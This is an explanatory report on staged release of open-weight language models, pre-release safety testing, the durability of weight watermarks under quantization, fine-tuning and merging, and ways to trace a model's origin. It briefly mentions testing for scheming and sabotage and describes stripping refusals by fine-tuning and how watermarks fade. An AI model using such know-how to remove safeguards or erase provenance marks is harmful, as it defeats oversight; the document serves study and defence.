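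### From defenders to the public

Thinking Machines argues that the risk of a release depends on both the model and how well prepared the world is. A model that finds software flaws does less damage once companies have fixed the flaws it can find, so a developer can use the time before release to help defenders. But defenders prepare by working with the model, and anyone who gets access might misuse it. The company therefore suggests giving access to small groups first.

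| Stage | Who gets access | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Early hosted access | Selected defenders | Find and fix weaknesses before attackers can use the model |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Vetted defenders | Build specialised defensive tools |
| White-box access, which lets people examine a model's internals | Vetted safety researchers | Learn how safeguards fail and what the model can do at worst |
| Monitored public access | Everyone, through hosted access | Look for patterns of misuse |
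| Weights | Everyone | Release full control, if the evidence supports it |

Early access follows a custom in computer security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and allows time for a fix. Anthropic did something similar when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of trusted organisations.

With hosted fine-tuning, customers train the model on their own data but the provider keeps the weights. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, says this provides most of the benefits of openness. That is true for a company that mainly wants a customised model, but not for one that wants privacy or independence from its supplier.

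In arguing for white-box access, the company says that people know how easily users can remove a model's refusals only because researchers could study open weights directly. A drawback of staging is that a vetting programme might exclude the people who would make the next such discovery, since it is hard to know in advance who they are.

### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Before releasing the Inkling models, Thinking Machines asked whether they would add material risk beyond that of models people could already download. Its staff tested them on weapons and hacking tasks, on direct requests for harmful content, and on harmful prompts paired with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages. Four outside organisations also got early access. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model, and Handshake AI tested how it dealt with vulnerable users. FAR.AI tried to draw out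 dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

The last test was the most informative for an open-weight release. Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then ran them through the weapons and hacking tests. This should reveal dangerous abilities that a model's refusals would otherwise hide. The altered versions did about as well as existing open-weight models, and the company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk.

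A few other developers run similar tests. The Swiss project behind *Apertus 1.5* (2026) tests versions of its models with the refusals removed, and gives early access to a security company and two government laboratories. OpenAI also fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful tasks before releasing it in 2025.

An important weakness of comparing a new model with existing open-weight models is that the baseline moves. If each developer only has to show that its model is not much more dangerous than the last one, ten releases could add up to a large increase in risk without any of them failing the test. Tse and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. The Inkling assessment is also weak evidence about how staging would work for a dangerous model, because the company found no reason to hold Inkling back.

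### Why downloads need lower thresholds

Concordia AI and Z.AI's framework, published in November 2026, gives a fuller account of when a developer should wait. It sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** The developer publishes the weights. The risk must be broadly acceptable even if someone strips out the safeguards.
- **Yellow:** The developer restricts or stages the release, for example by giving access to vetted researchers or by hosting the model while it considers releasing the weights.
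- **Red:** The developer suspends the release until it has evaluated the model again.

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should reach the yellow or red zone at a lower capability level than a hosted one. A hosting provider can block access to some dangerous capabilities, whereas anyone can use published weights immediately, including groups with a developer's resources. A professional team can also remove the safeguards and publish the result for unskilled users. The framework therefore judges a hosted model by what it does with its safeguards in place, but an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced group could get it to do.

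The zone also depends on society's resilience. A model could be too dangerous to release this year but acceptable next year if hospitals and power companies improve their defences. This gives developers a reason to reconsider models they have held back. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement rather than a separate test for each factor, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones.

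### GLM-5.3

The framework's example of a staged release is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026, the company said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.AI had trained the model to find flaws, but its model card, *GLM-5.3*, says these abilities developed faster than expected. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit real flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for its predecessor and 76.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

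Z.AI gave selected security partners access in controlled settings and offered the model through subscriptions and an API while the weights were still pending, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The weights came out on 25 August, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, so the delay lasted 11 days. In eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

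It is hard to tell how much the delay achieved. Z.AI said it would use the time to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, but it later acknowledged in its framework with Concordia AI that a few steps of fine-tuning can often remove them. So the main lasting benefit was probably the head start for defenders. eWeek reports that Z.AI had documented 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, and 11 days is very little time to fix that many.

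Z.AI also announced the release date before it had finished testing. It could have postponed the release if the results were bad, but only by breaking a public promise. The model card gives detailed capability scores but no safety test results, so it doesn't show what evidence persuaded the company to go ahead.

Z.AI kept one form of control in the licence. Businesses that sell access to the model must pass a Z.AI security review if they and their affiliates have more than $10 billion in yearly revenue. noze notes that Z.AI decides the scope and method of this review. The requirement may influence the largest hosting companies, but it doesn't apply to private users or small hosts.

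Some evidence suggests that fears about open-weight models' hacking abilities were exaggerated. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in British and American tests, Kimi K3 failed to run arbitrary code, the most severe outcome, on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. With their safeguards off, the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks. But GLM-5.3 did much better than K3 on ExploitBench in Z.AI's own tests, so K3's failure isn't very reassuring.

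### Mandatory testing and tiers of access

Z.AI chose to delay GLM-5.3, but another company might have published it immediately. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants governments to require safety testing before release. The requirement would cover all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, but exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, he rejected a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thinks testing would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate because it also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

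Amodei agrees with much of the technology companies' open letter, but not with its view of attackers and defenders. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon while defences take years to develop. He wants rigorous testing to answer such questions. Testing can show how much a model helps an attacker, but not how quickly a country can make and distribute a vaccine.

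The statement doesn't specify what should happen to a model that fails the tests. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that mandatory reviews have no force unless governments ban the models that fail them. A person could consistently oppose a general ban on open-weight models but support banning a particular one. Anthropic would benefit commercially from rules that slowed its open-weight competitors, though its own models would have to pass the same tests.

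Other proposals would match access to risk. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes keeping most models open but restricting those that exceed a safety threshold and still have clear scientific value. Verified researchers could download the weights under rules like those of medical databases such as UK Biobank, or work with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. The sandbox is safer because weights from a restricted download can leak, as LLaMA's did.

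Tests also need to suit the way a developer releases its model. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) argues that most existing evaluation practices were designed for closed models and miss risks specific to open weights. The paper reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family fulfilled all four of the proposed approaches (PE1 to PE4), and most fulfilled none. If regulators had required all four, they would have delayed almost every family in the review.

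### Who decides that the evidence is enough

Thinking Machines chose the tests for Inkling, picked the outside testers and made the final decision. Developers commonly keep this control even when outsiders are closely involved. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method OpenAI used to test gpt-oss but did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights (METR, 2025). Such review can improve the evidence, but the developer still decides how much risk other people should bear.

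The tests on gpt-oss show how much judgement this involves. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. According to Zhang, OpenAI concluded that releasing the model could add new biological capabilities. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, say OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss posed no greater danger than existing models. Both accounts could be roughly right if the increase was small, but OpenAI still had to decide that a small increase was acceptable. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests.

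Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, compare three ways of deciding who may use a model. Developers can act quickly, but nobody verifies their decisions. Legal thresholds have authority but are imprecise and slow to change. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes. Özcan and colleagues also want these institutes to develop risk thresholds and testing methods.

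An independent body would reduce the conflict of interest, but it would have to work quickly. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, completed its assessment of Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the weights came out. It evaluated K3 before release, which shows that it can work faster. Supporters of unrestricted release could object that a government body with power over releases might block models for political reasons.

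Whoever decides when to widen access will need criteria, and the developers admit these are unfinished. Thinking Machines says it still has to work out what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, how uncertainty should affect that decision, what should trigger a pause and how to measure society's readiness. It plans to publish stop conditions later. Tse and colleagues also say they don't offer definitive answers. They deserve credit for their openness, but without such criteria a developer could justify almost any release date.

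### When "not yet" becomes "never"

A developer may never be able to prove that a capable model is safe. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

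Much therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. If developers must show that a model is safe before they publish it, the most capable models may never be released, but if critics must show that a model is dangerous, weak testing will make release more likely.

Some supporters of restricted access accept that certain models may never be released openly. Toh and Jain would bar public downloads of models in their top tier and give access only to vetted organisations. Özcan and colleagues ask whether some future models will be too capable for any safe form of openness, and suggest that leaving most of the world without access to them may turn out to be the safest course.

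Thinking Machines is more optimistic and expects that better defences could make a model less risky to release. It is studying whether developers can remove dangerous capabilities without making models less useful. Early research suggests that leaving hazardous material out of the training data reduces a model's dangerous knowledge but has little effect on unrelated abilities. Tse and colleagues point out that someone could still give the model the missing information later. Özcan and colleagues add that better watermarks and tracing could eventually allow developers to release more capable models, so marking and staging could work together.

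There is also one early case, GPT-2, in which "not yet" did end in release.

The usual reply to worries about endless delay is that a premature release is irreversible and a delay is not. This is a good argument for some delay. A simple calculation helps to show how much. Suppose that:

- *p* is the probability that releasing the model now would cause serious additional harm;
- *q* is the probability that waiting would prevent that harm, because tests reveal the danger or defenders have time to prepare;
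- *H* is the size of the harm; and
- *c* is the cost of the delay, measured in the same units as *H*.

Waiting is worthwhile on average if *p* × *q* × *H* is greater than *c*. If there is a 2% chance of serious harm (*p*) and a 50% chance that waiting would prevent it (*q*), the harm (*H*) has to be more than 100 times as large as the loss from the delay (*c*). A pandemic would easily meet this condition, but a modest increase in spam might not.

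The calculation also shows why irreversibility can't justify waiting forever. If the developer has stopped learning from its tests and defenders have stopped preparing, *q* is close to zero and further delay achieves almost nothing. *H* falls if another company is about to publish a similar model, since attackers could use that one instead. Lawfare observes that Kimi K2.5 came out about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Kimi K2.5 was less capable, but open-weight models were improving quickly.

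One drawback of delaying wider access is that the developer decides in the meantime who counts as a trusted defender. Axios reports that Hugging Face used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to investigate its breach. If that model had still been in an early stage of release, Hugging Face would have needed Z.AI's approval first.

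## Whether a watermark in the weights survives changes to the model

Marking a model's weights achieves little if the mark disappears when people adapt the model. Most downstream developers have no interest in the mark, but they may weaken it by accident when they quantize, fine-tune or merge the model. Gloaguen and colleagues call a mark's ability to withstand such changes durability, as distinct from robustness, which concerns edits to the generated text. Someone deliberately trying to remove a mark can often weaken it more than ordinary adaptation does, so tests of ordinary changes tend to overstate how well it would survive an attack.

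### How a green-list watermark works

Many text watermarks derive from a design by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, which *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) explains and tests. Before the model picks a token, a program combines the previous token with a secret key to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The split looks random to anyone without the key. The green list holds a fixed share of the vocabulary, *γ* (gamma). The program then adds a constant, *δ* (delta), to the score of every green token, which multiplies the odds of a green token by *e* to the power *δ*.

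The mark is weaker in predictable text, such as arithmetic, because one token is often far more likely than the rest. With *γ* at 0.25 and *δ* at 2, a common setting, the green share rises from 25% to about 71% if every token is equally likely. But if a red token has a 99% probability, as it might halfway through a famous quotation, the chance of a green one rises only from 1% to about 7%.

To test a text, the detector uses the key to work out which tokens were green and computes

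*z* = (*g* − *γn*) / √(*nγ*(1 − *γ*))

where

- *n* is the number of tokens in the text;
- *g* is the number of green tokens among them;
- *γ* is the share of the vocabulary that is green; and
- *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds the average for unmarked text.

The formula assumes that each token of an unmarked text has the same independent chance, *γ*, of being green. Repeated phrases break this assumption, which is a good reason to count each repeated phrase only once.

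For example, if a key makes half the vocabulary green, an unmarked text of 300 tokens would have 150 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 8.66. If the text has 180, *z* is 30 / 8.66, or about 3.46. Only about one unmarked text in 3,700 would score that high.

Suppose that someone fine-tunes the model and the green share falls from 60% to 54%. A 300-token text then has 162 green tokens and *z* falls to about 1.39, which about one unmarked text in 12 would reach. The excess over one half has fallen from ten percentage points to four, a factor of 2.5. Since *z* grows only with the square root of the text's length, the detector needs 2.5², or 6.25, times as much text to get back to 3.46. That is 1,875 tokens, or around 1,400 English words, a length that few fraudulent emails or social media posts reach.

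Researchers usually report a true positive rate, which is the share of marked texts that the detector catches, at a chosen false positive rate. For a false positive rate of 5%, the detector flags every text with a *z* above about 1.64, and for 1% the threshold is about 2.33. In the example, the detector would catch about 97% of the original model's texts at the 5% setting and 88% at the 1% setting. After fine-tuning, these rates would fall to about 40% and 17%. A true positive rate therefore means little without the false positive rate and the length of the texts.

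### Teaching the pattern to the model

Standard software for running downloaded weights doesn't add *δ* to the green tokens, so users can lose the watermark without meaning to, as Gu and colleagues point out.

Their solution is watermark distillation. One copy of the model, with the green-list program attached, serves as a teacher, and the developer trains a second copy to imitate it. The second copy can learn either by matching the teacher's next-token probabilities across a large body of ordinary text or by training on texts the teacher wrote, which took 640,000 samples in the experiments. Either way, the second copy favours green tokens without special software, and the original detector works on its output.

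Gu and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 2 7B, using texts of 200 tokens. With the common setting and a green list that depended on one preceding token, the median text from the model that matched the teacher's probabilities had a score that only about one in 140 million unmarked texts would reach. The mark also persisted when they changed how randomly the model picked tokens. But when the list depended on two preceding tokens, a tenth of unmarked texts would reach the median score. Training for five times as long reduced this to about one in 80. The mark is probably harder to learn in this case because the model has to learn a different arbitrary list for every context, and there are vastly more pairs of tokens than single ones.

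The mark also made the text worse by the usual measure, perplexity, a rough guide to fluency that is lower when a text is more predictable to another language model. Perplexity was 11.8 for the unmarked model's texts and 17.6 for the marked model's. Most of the increase came from the watermark, since the teacher's own texts scored 16.5.

Watermark distillation works badly on a model that has already been specialised. In *WAPITI*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried three ways of combining it with fine-tuning for mathematics. Each time, the model's score on a test of school mathematics fell almost to zero and the mark was barely detectable. They had more success when they distilled a watermark into the general model, calculated how much each weight had changed, and added these changes to the specialised model. This largely preserved its mathematical ability, and a randomly chosen marked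 text scored higher for the watermark than a randomly chosen unmarked one about 92% of the time.

The method would help a developer that releases a general model along with several specialised versions, because one round of distillation can serve all of them. Chen and colleagues also present it as a defence against later fine-tuning. But a developer can apply the method only to models it has, and most derivatives come from downstream developers who never send them back.

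### Adding the pattern directly

A developer can also write a mark into the weights without training. Christ and colleagues do this by adding their random numbers to the output biases, the constants that the model's last layer adds to the tokens' scores in every context. The result resembles a fixed green list, except that it favours some tokens more strongly than others. In their tests, a detector that added up the random numbers did considerably better than one that only counted the favoured tokens.

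GaussMark, designed by Block and colleagues, extends the idea to ordinary weights inside the model. The developer picks a group of weights and adds a little random noise to each, keeping the noise secret as the key. To test a text, the detector runs the original, unmarked model and calculates whether raising or lowering each chosen weight would make the text more likely. If these directions match the noise more closely than chance would explain, the text probably came from the marked model.

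GaussMark's error rate is easy to calculate. For any text unrelated to the key, the score follows a standard normal distribution, so a threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1%. However, running the detector requires the original model as well as the key, and testing a text takes more computation than counting green tokens.

More noise makes the mark easier to detect but damages the model. Zhao, Wu and Block (2025) try to improve this trade-off in *MarkTune*. They begin with a small amount of noise and then train the model on its own texts, rewarding it for high GaussMark scores. To preserve quality, they also penalise the model for drifting away from good human writing. They don't require it to stay close to the original model, because a stronger mark necessarily moves it away.

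For 200-token texts at a 1% false positive rate, MarkTune raised the detection rate from GaussMark's 71.2% to 98.2% on Llama 2 7B. On Qwen3-4B, a smaller and newer Alibaba model, the rate rose from 78.8% to 96.4%. Perplexity was also slightly lower with MarkTune on both models. Zhao and colleagues ran all these tests without giving the detector the prompt, which an investigator would rarely have.

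OpenStamp, with its altered final layer, also belongs to this group.

### A proof about quality

The theorem of Christ and colleagues, that removing their mark damages the model, rests on a comparison of two distances.

Let *n* be the number of tokens in the vocabulary and *ε* (epsilon) the standard deviation of the random numbers. The original biases are a list of *n* numbers, which can be treated as a point in *n*-dimensional space. Adding the mark moves this point by a distance of about *ε*√*n*. By the theorem, if someone then produces biases without a detectable mark, these will almost certainly lie more than *εn* / √(log *n*) from the original. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this is about 60 times as far as the mark moved them.

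The space of possible weights has so many dimensions that nearly every direction is almost at right angles to the one that leads back to the original weights. Someone who doesn't know that direction therefore has to change the weights a great deal to make any progress along it.

The theorem needs several assumptions, and some of them are demanding:

- **Knowledge.** A person who sees the marked biases can only guess that each original value lay somewhere around the marked one, with an uncertainty of *ε*. Someone who has an unmarked copy knows much more than this. So, probably, does anyone familiar with the architecture, because Llama, Qwen and Mistral models have no output biases by default and the developer would have to add them.
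- **Quality.** The theorem measures quality by the distance between two lists of numbers. This is only a stand-in for how well the model writes.
- **Which weights change.** The part of the proof that concerns detection from text covers changes to the output biases only. Fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout the model. Christ and colleagues argue informally that other changes wouldn't make the task easier, but leave the proof to future work.
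- **The text.** The model must have had a real choice between tokens at many points, and the text must contain enough different tokens.

The last condition matters even when the others hold. If *T* is the number of different tokens in a text, the proof guarantees that the detector misses at most a share of about *e* to the power −*ε*⁴*T* of marked texts. When *ε* is 0.3, this bound is too weak to be useful until *T* reaches about 125. Christ and colleagues tested responses of about 300 tokens, and the vast majority had fewer than 100 different tokens. Their guarantee is therefore useful mainly for long texts or strong marks.

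The experiments are more informative about short texts. On OPT-1.3B, a small Meta model, the detector caught at least 80% of responses when *ε* was 0.5 or more. On the larger OPT-6.7B, the rate stayed above 80% after random changes to the biases of the same size as the mark, if *ε* was at least 0.6. When the random changes were twice as large and *ε* was 1, the detector still caught at least half of the responses, but another language model rated the writing's quality zero out of 100. These results fit the theorem, but fine-tuning doesn't change weights at random, so the results are little evidence of whether the mark would survive ordinary use.

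### Tests of ordinary changes

In February 2025, Gloaguen and colleagues compared the existing methods under the changes people most often make to models. They marked Llama 2 7B with each method, altered the weights and generated 100 texts of 200 tokens each. The table gives the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 5%.

| Change to the marked model | Distilled green list | Altered output biases | GaussMark |
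|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Quantization to four bits | 98–99% | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Pruning half of the weights | 98–100% | Not tested | 91–97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 93% | 68% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 24% | 48% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 23% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 500 steps | 75% | 67% | 69% |
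| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 51% | 66% |

With only 100 texts per test, a rate near 50% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance. The differences between kinds of change to the model are much larger. All three marks survived quantization, and the two that Gloaguen and colleagues tested against pruning survived that too, but none survived fine-tuning on web text.

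One would expect a watermark to survive quantization and pruning better than fine-tuning. Good quantization and pruning methods are designed to preserve a model's behaviour, which includes the watermark. Fine-tuning is meant to change that behaviour, and its training data contain red and green tokens in their usual proportions, so each step moves the model back towards unmarked writing. OpenStamp followed this pattern in tests by Shekhar and colleagues.

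The rates for watermarks that alter output biases should be read with some caution. This mark survived merging very well, but it would require an unusual architecture, and Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that it isn't durable for current models.

Many people fine-tune with LoRA, a technique that uses fewer computing resources by training a small set of additional numbers and leaving the original weights unchanged. LoRA weakened the watermarks less than ordinary fine-tuning did. After 500 steps of LoRA on web text, the detector identified 76% of texts with the distilled green list, compared with 35% after ordinary fine-tuning. After 2,500 steps of LoRA on mathematics, it still identified 99%.

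The results for mathematics somewhat overstate how well the mark survives, because Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on mathematics but tested it on continuations of news articles. When they tested it on mathematics, the mark was significantly weaker. If a downstream developer builds a mathematics tutor, it will mostly generate mathematics, so the mark fades fastest in the text the new model is most likely to produce.

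Gloaguen and colleagues concluded that no existing watermark was durable enough. They tried to improve one by distilling it into GPT-2, which is small enough for such experiments, using about nine billion tokens of text instead of the usual 40 million or so. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, the detector identified 91% of 200-token texts from the model with the longer training and 66% from the model with the usual training, at a 5% false positive rate. After fine-tuning on web text, the gap was smaller, at 84% and 73%.

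They also trained a GPT-2 model from scratch on the teacher's marked probabilities, so it had never learned to write unmarked text. It kept its mark better during fine-tuning on mathematics, at 96%, but slightly worse on web text, at 79%. Both procedures would take a lot of computing for a large model, since the developer has to run a teacher throughout billions of tokens of training. A result from GPT-2 also may not hold for a model hundreds of times larger.

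### Training a mark to withstand fine-tuning

Later methods prepare the watermark before release to survive changes to the model. The best documented is OpenMark, which Xue, Zhao and colleagues designed to fix two weaknesses of distillation (*OpenMarkX*, 2025).

One weakness is that the model never learns the teacher's green lists perfectly, but the detector still tests for them. OpenMark has no fixed lists. It uses a small additional network that reads the preceding ten words and gives every token in the vocabulary a score between −1 and 1. The developer trains this network together with the language model, so the scores can form a pattern that is easy for the model to learn. After release, the developer keeps the network as its detector and averages the scores of the tokens in a suspect text.

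The other weakness is that fine-tuning can remove the mark. Xue and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary text quickly weakened a mark, whereas fine-tuning on marked text preserved it. During training, they estimate which small change to the weights would weaken the mark most, then adjust the model so that such changes weaken it less.

The table compares OpenMark with three distilled watermarks on Llama 3 8B, using texts of 200 tokens. It shows true positive rates at a 5% false positive rate, with those at 1% in brackets. The right-hand column shows the highest rate among the three distilled watermarks.

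| Change to the marked model | OpenMark | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% (92%) | 96% (84%) |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 57% (28%) | 34% (14%) |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 300 steps | 70% (43%) | 48% (22%) |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 1,500 steps | 37% (17%) | 23% (8%) |
| Fine-tuning on computer code, 300 steps | 71% (43%) | 65% (41%) |
| Fine-tuning on computer code, 1,500 steps | 39% (17%) | 30% (12%) |

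OpenMark led in every row of the table, though only narrowly after brief fine-tuning on code. But the detection rates were low. After 1,500 steps on mathematics, the detector missed almost two thirds of the marked texts at the 5% setting and five sixths at the 1% setting. These results happen to be close to those for the weakened mark in the worked example, which would have been detected in 40% and 17% of 300-token texts. The test texts were again general prose, so the model's mathematical writing would probably carry an even weaker mark.

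More training data made a larger difference than the new method did. When Xue and colleagues increased the text used for distillation from 32 million to 160 million tokens, the true positive rate after 1,500 steps on mathematics rose from 29% to 72%, at the 5% setting. After an equal merge, it rose from 49% to 69%. This agrees with the GPT-2 experiment and is the most encouraging result so far for durability under fine-tuning. However, perplexity also rose from 4.0 to 5.3, compared with 3.6 for the unmarked model. Xue and colleagues call the increase moderate, but a developer competing with unmarked models might consider it large.

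Only comparisons within one experiment show which method is better. OpenMark's 37% after 1,500 steps therefore does not establish that it is worse than the distilled green list for which Gloaguen and colleagues measured 55% after 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics. The error rate and text length are the same, but the models and training settings differ. A distilled green list fell to 38% after 600 steps on Llama 3 8B in the test by Xue and colleagues, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues still measured 75% after 500 steps on Llama 2 7B. Part of that gap may come from the newer model or from a harsher fine-tuning procedure.

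Zhao and colleagues also found that MarkTune kept substantial detection power after up to 1,500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning on web text, while GaussMark and a distilled green list did not. MarkTune's mark faded about as fast as the others, and they attribute its advantage to its greater strength at the start. LoRA does less damage than full fine-tuning in other tests, so this isn't good evidence that MarkTune would survive full fine-tuning.

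### Merging

Merging models takes little compute and is popular. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have shared over 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. A downstream developer may combine a model that is good at German with one that is good at mathematics, or merge a specialised model with the general one it came from to recover skills lost during fine-tuning.

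Earlier tests mostly merged the marked model with its own unmarked original. This is easy to reproduce but rather unrealistic, because a developer that wants its mark to last wouldn't publish the original. In practice, the models in a merge will often all descend from the marked release, so each carries some of the mark, weakened by fine-tuning.

Scharff and colleagues train the watermark to survive merging while they distil it into the model. At every training step, they temporarily average the current weights with those of the unmarked original, in random proportions. They then measure how much this averaged model differs from the watermarked teacher, and adjust the actual model to reduce the difference. The model learns a mark that remains detectable when its weights make up only part of a merged model.

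They tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. Before any changes, the detector caught 98.0% of English texts at a 1% false positive rate, almost the same as the 98.7% for ordinary distillation. They then fine-tuned one copy on mathematics and another on German, and merged the two in equal parts. The next table gives the true positive rates at the same 1% false positive rate, based on 500 prompts. The "before" columns show the higher of the two fine-tuned models' rates for each kind of text.

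| Kind of text | Ordinary distillation, before merging | Ordinary distillation, merged | Merge training, before merging | Merge training, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.4% | 34.8% | 36.1% | 47.0% |
| German | 41.4% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 70.4% |
| Mathematics | 25.0% | 8.3% | 28.5% | 53.0% |

Merging weakened the mark further in German and mathematics with ordinary distillation, but partly restored it with the new training. Each round of fine-tuning may have damaged the mark in a different way. Averaging the two models would then halve both kinds of damage while keeping what the models share, and the new training makes the mark readable even at reduced strength. The merged model was about as good at mathematics and German as one made from ordinary marked models, so the mark didn't prevent it from combining the two skills.

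Merge training does very little to protect the watermark when a company fine-tunes the model without merging it. Most of the mark is lost with or without this training. After fine-tuning on German, the detector caught 33.8% of English texts with merge training and 35.4% without it. For German texts, the rates were 17.1% and 14.0%.

Scharff and colleagues also tested two alternatives to the green list. An equal merge with the unmarked original reduced their true positive rates on English text from between 87% and 90% to 7% and 2%, but with merge training the rates stayed at about 88% and 87%. On the smaller Qwen 2.5 3B, merge training raised the rate for a green list only from 27.4% to 44.8%. An equal merge also reduced GaussMark's rate from 89% to 34%, and Scharff and colleagues haven't yet adapted their training to it.

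The results cover three merging techniques and chains of two or three merges. Models on public platforms can have longer histories, with more fine-tuning between merges. The marked models also wrote somewhat less fluent text, as measured by perplexity. On English text, perplexity was 3.8 for the unmarked model, 5.4 after ordinary distillation and 5.7 with merge training. Scores on most tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by only two or three percentage points, though.

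### Combining many weak signals

All of these tests measure whether the detector can recognise one short text, but an investigator may have more text to check. At the 54% green share of the worked example, 10,000 tokens, or about 50 texts of 200 tokens, would give a *z* of 8, which practically never happens by chance. The posts of a single busy account could therefore be enough.

The calculation assumes that one model wrote all the posts. If a person wrote half of them, the green share would fall to 52% and *z* to 4. That would still be strong evidence if only one account were tested, but weaker if a platform tested millions, since some would reach 4 by chance. It is easier to test a particular company suspected of using a model, because an investigator can collect as much text as they need from its service, as in the tests by Xu and colleagues.

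## Whether a model's origin can be established from outside

An investigator who can collect plenty of text from a service may be able to detect a watermark in it, but only if the developer planted one. Many people who want to identify the model behind a product have no watermark to look for, and how much they can find out depends largely on what material they can obtain.

| Method | What it requires | Who can usually run it |
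|---|---|---|
| Planted fingerprint | The secret, and a service that answers prompts | The developer |
| Comparison of weights | Both models' files | Anyone, if both models are open-weight |
| Training-order test | The order of the training data, and the suspected model's answers or texts | The developer, or anyone if the data are public |
| Analysis of writing style | Texts from the suspected model and from each candidate | Anyone |
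| Model card | An honest and well-informed uploader | Anyone |

### How an outsider identified Composer 2

The best-documented identification of an undeclared base model, Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's Composer 2, came from intercepted network traffic and used none of the technical methods in the table. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer who posts as Fynn set up a proxy server, a program that relays traffic between an app and the company's servers, and used it to read Cursor's requests. One request contained the model's internal name, which included "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317". Fynn concluded that Composer 2 was Kimi K2.5 with reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.

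Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) confirms that Kimi K2.5 was the base model and describes two rounds of further training, one on a large body of text, mostly code, and one using reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

Fynn succeeded because Cursor had left the model ID visible. The previous version, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well. Fynn advised the company to "at least rename the model ID". If Cursor had done so, an outsider would have needed evidence from the model's behaviour, and Composer 2 would have been a hard case. A Cursor executive told users that only about a quarter of the computing used to create the model went into its base, eWeek reported. By that figure, Cursor's own training would have used about three times as much computing as Kimi's, far more than most tests of provenance methods allow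 for.

### Secret prompts with planned answers

A developer that expects disputes over a model's origin can train the model before release to give set answers to secret prompts, like the triggers that Xu and colleagues tested. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) presented the first method of this kind for models that generate text. Some early methods used strings of random tokens as prompts, which someone hosting the model can easily recognise and refuse to answer.

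Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, used ordinary-looking prompts instead and put 24,576 of them into Llama 3.1 8B. They proceeded as follows:

1. A public Llama model writes the prompts, each 16 tokens long.
2. For each prompt, the developer ranks the possible next tokens by probability and sets aside the top ones, which together account for 80%. It then picks the answer at random from the next three.
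3. The developer fine-tunes the model to give these answers. To protect the model's other abilities, it keeps averaging the weights with the original ones and mixes in text that the original model wrote.

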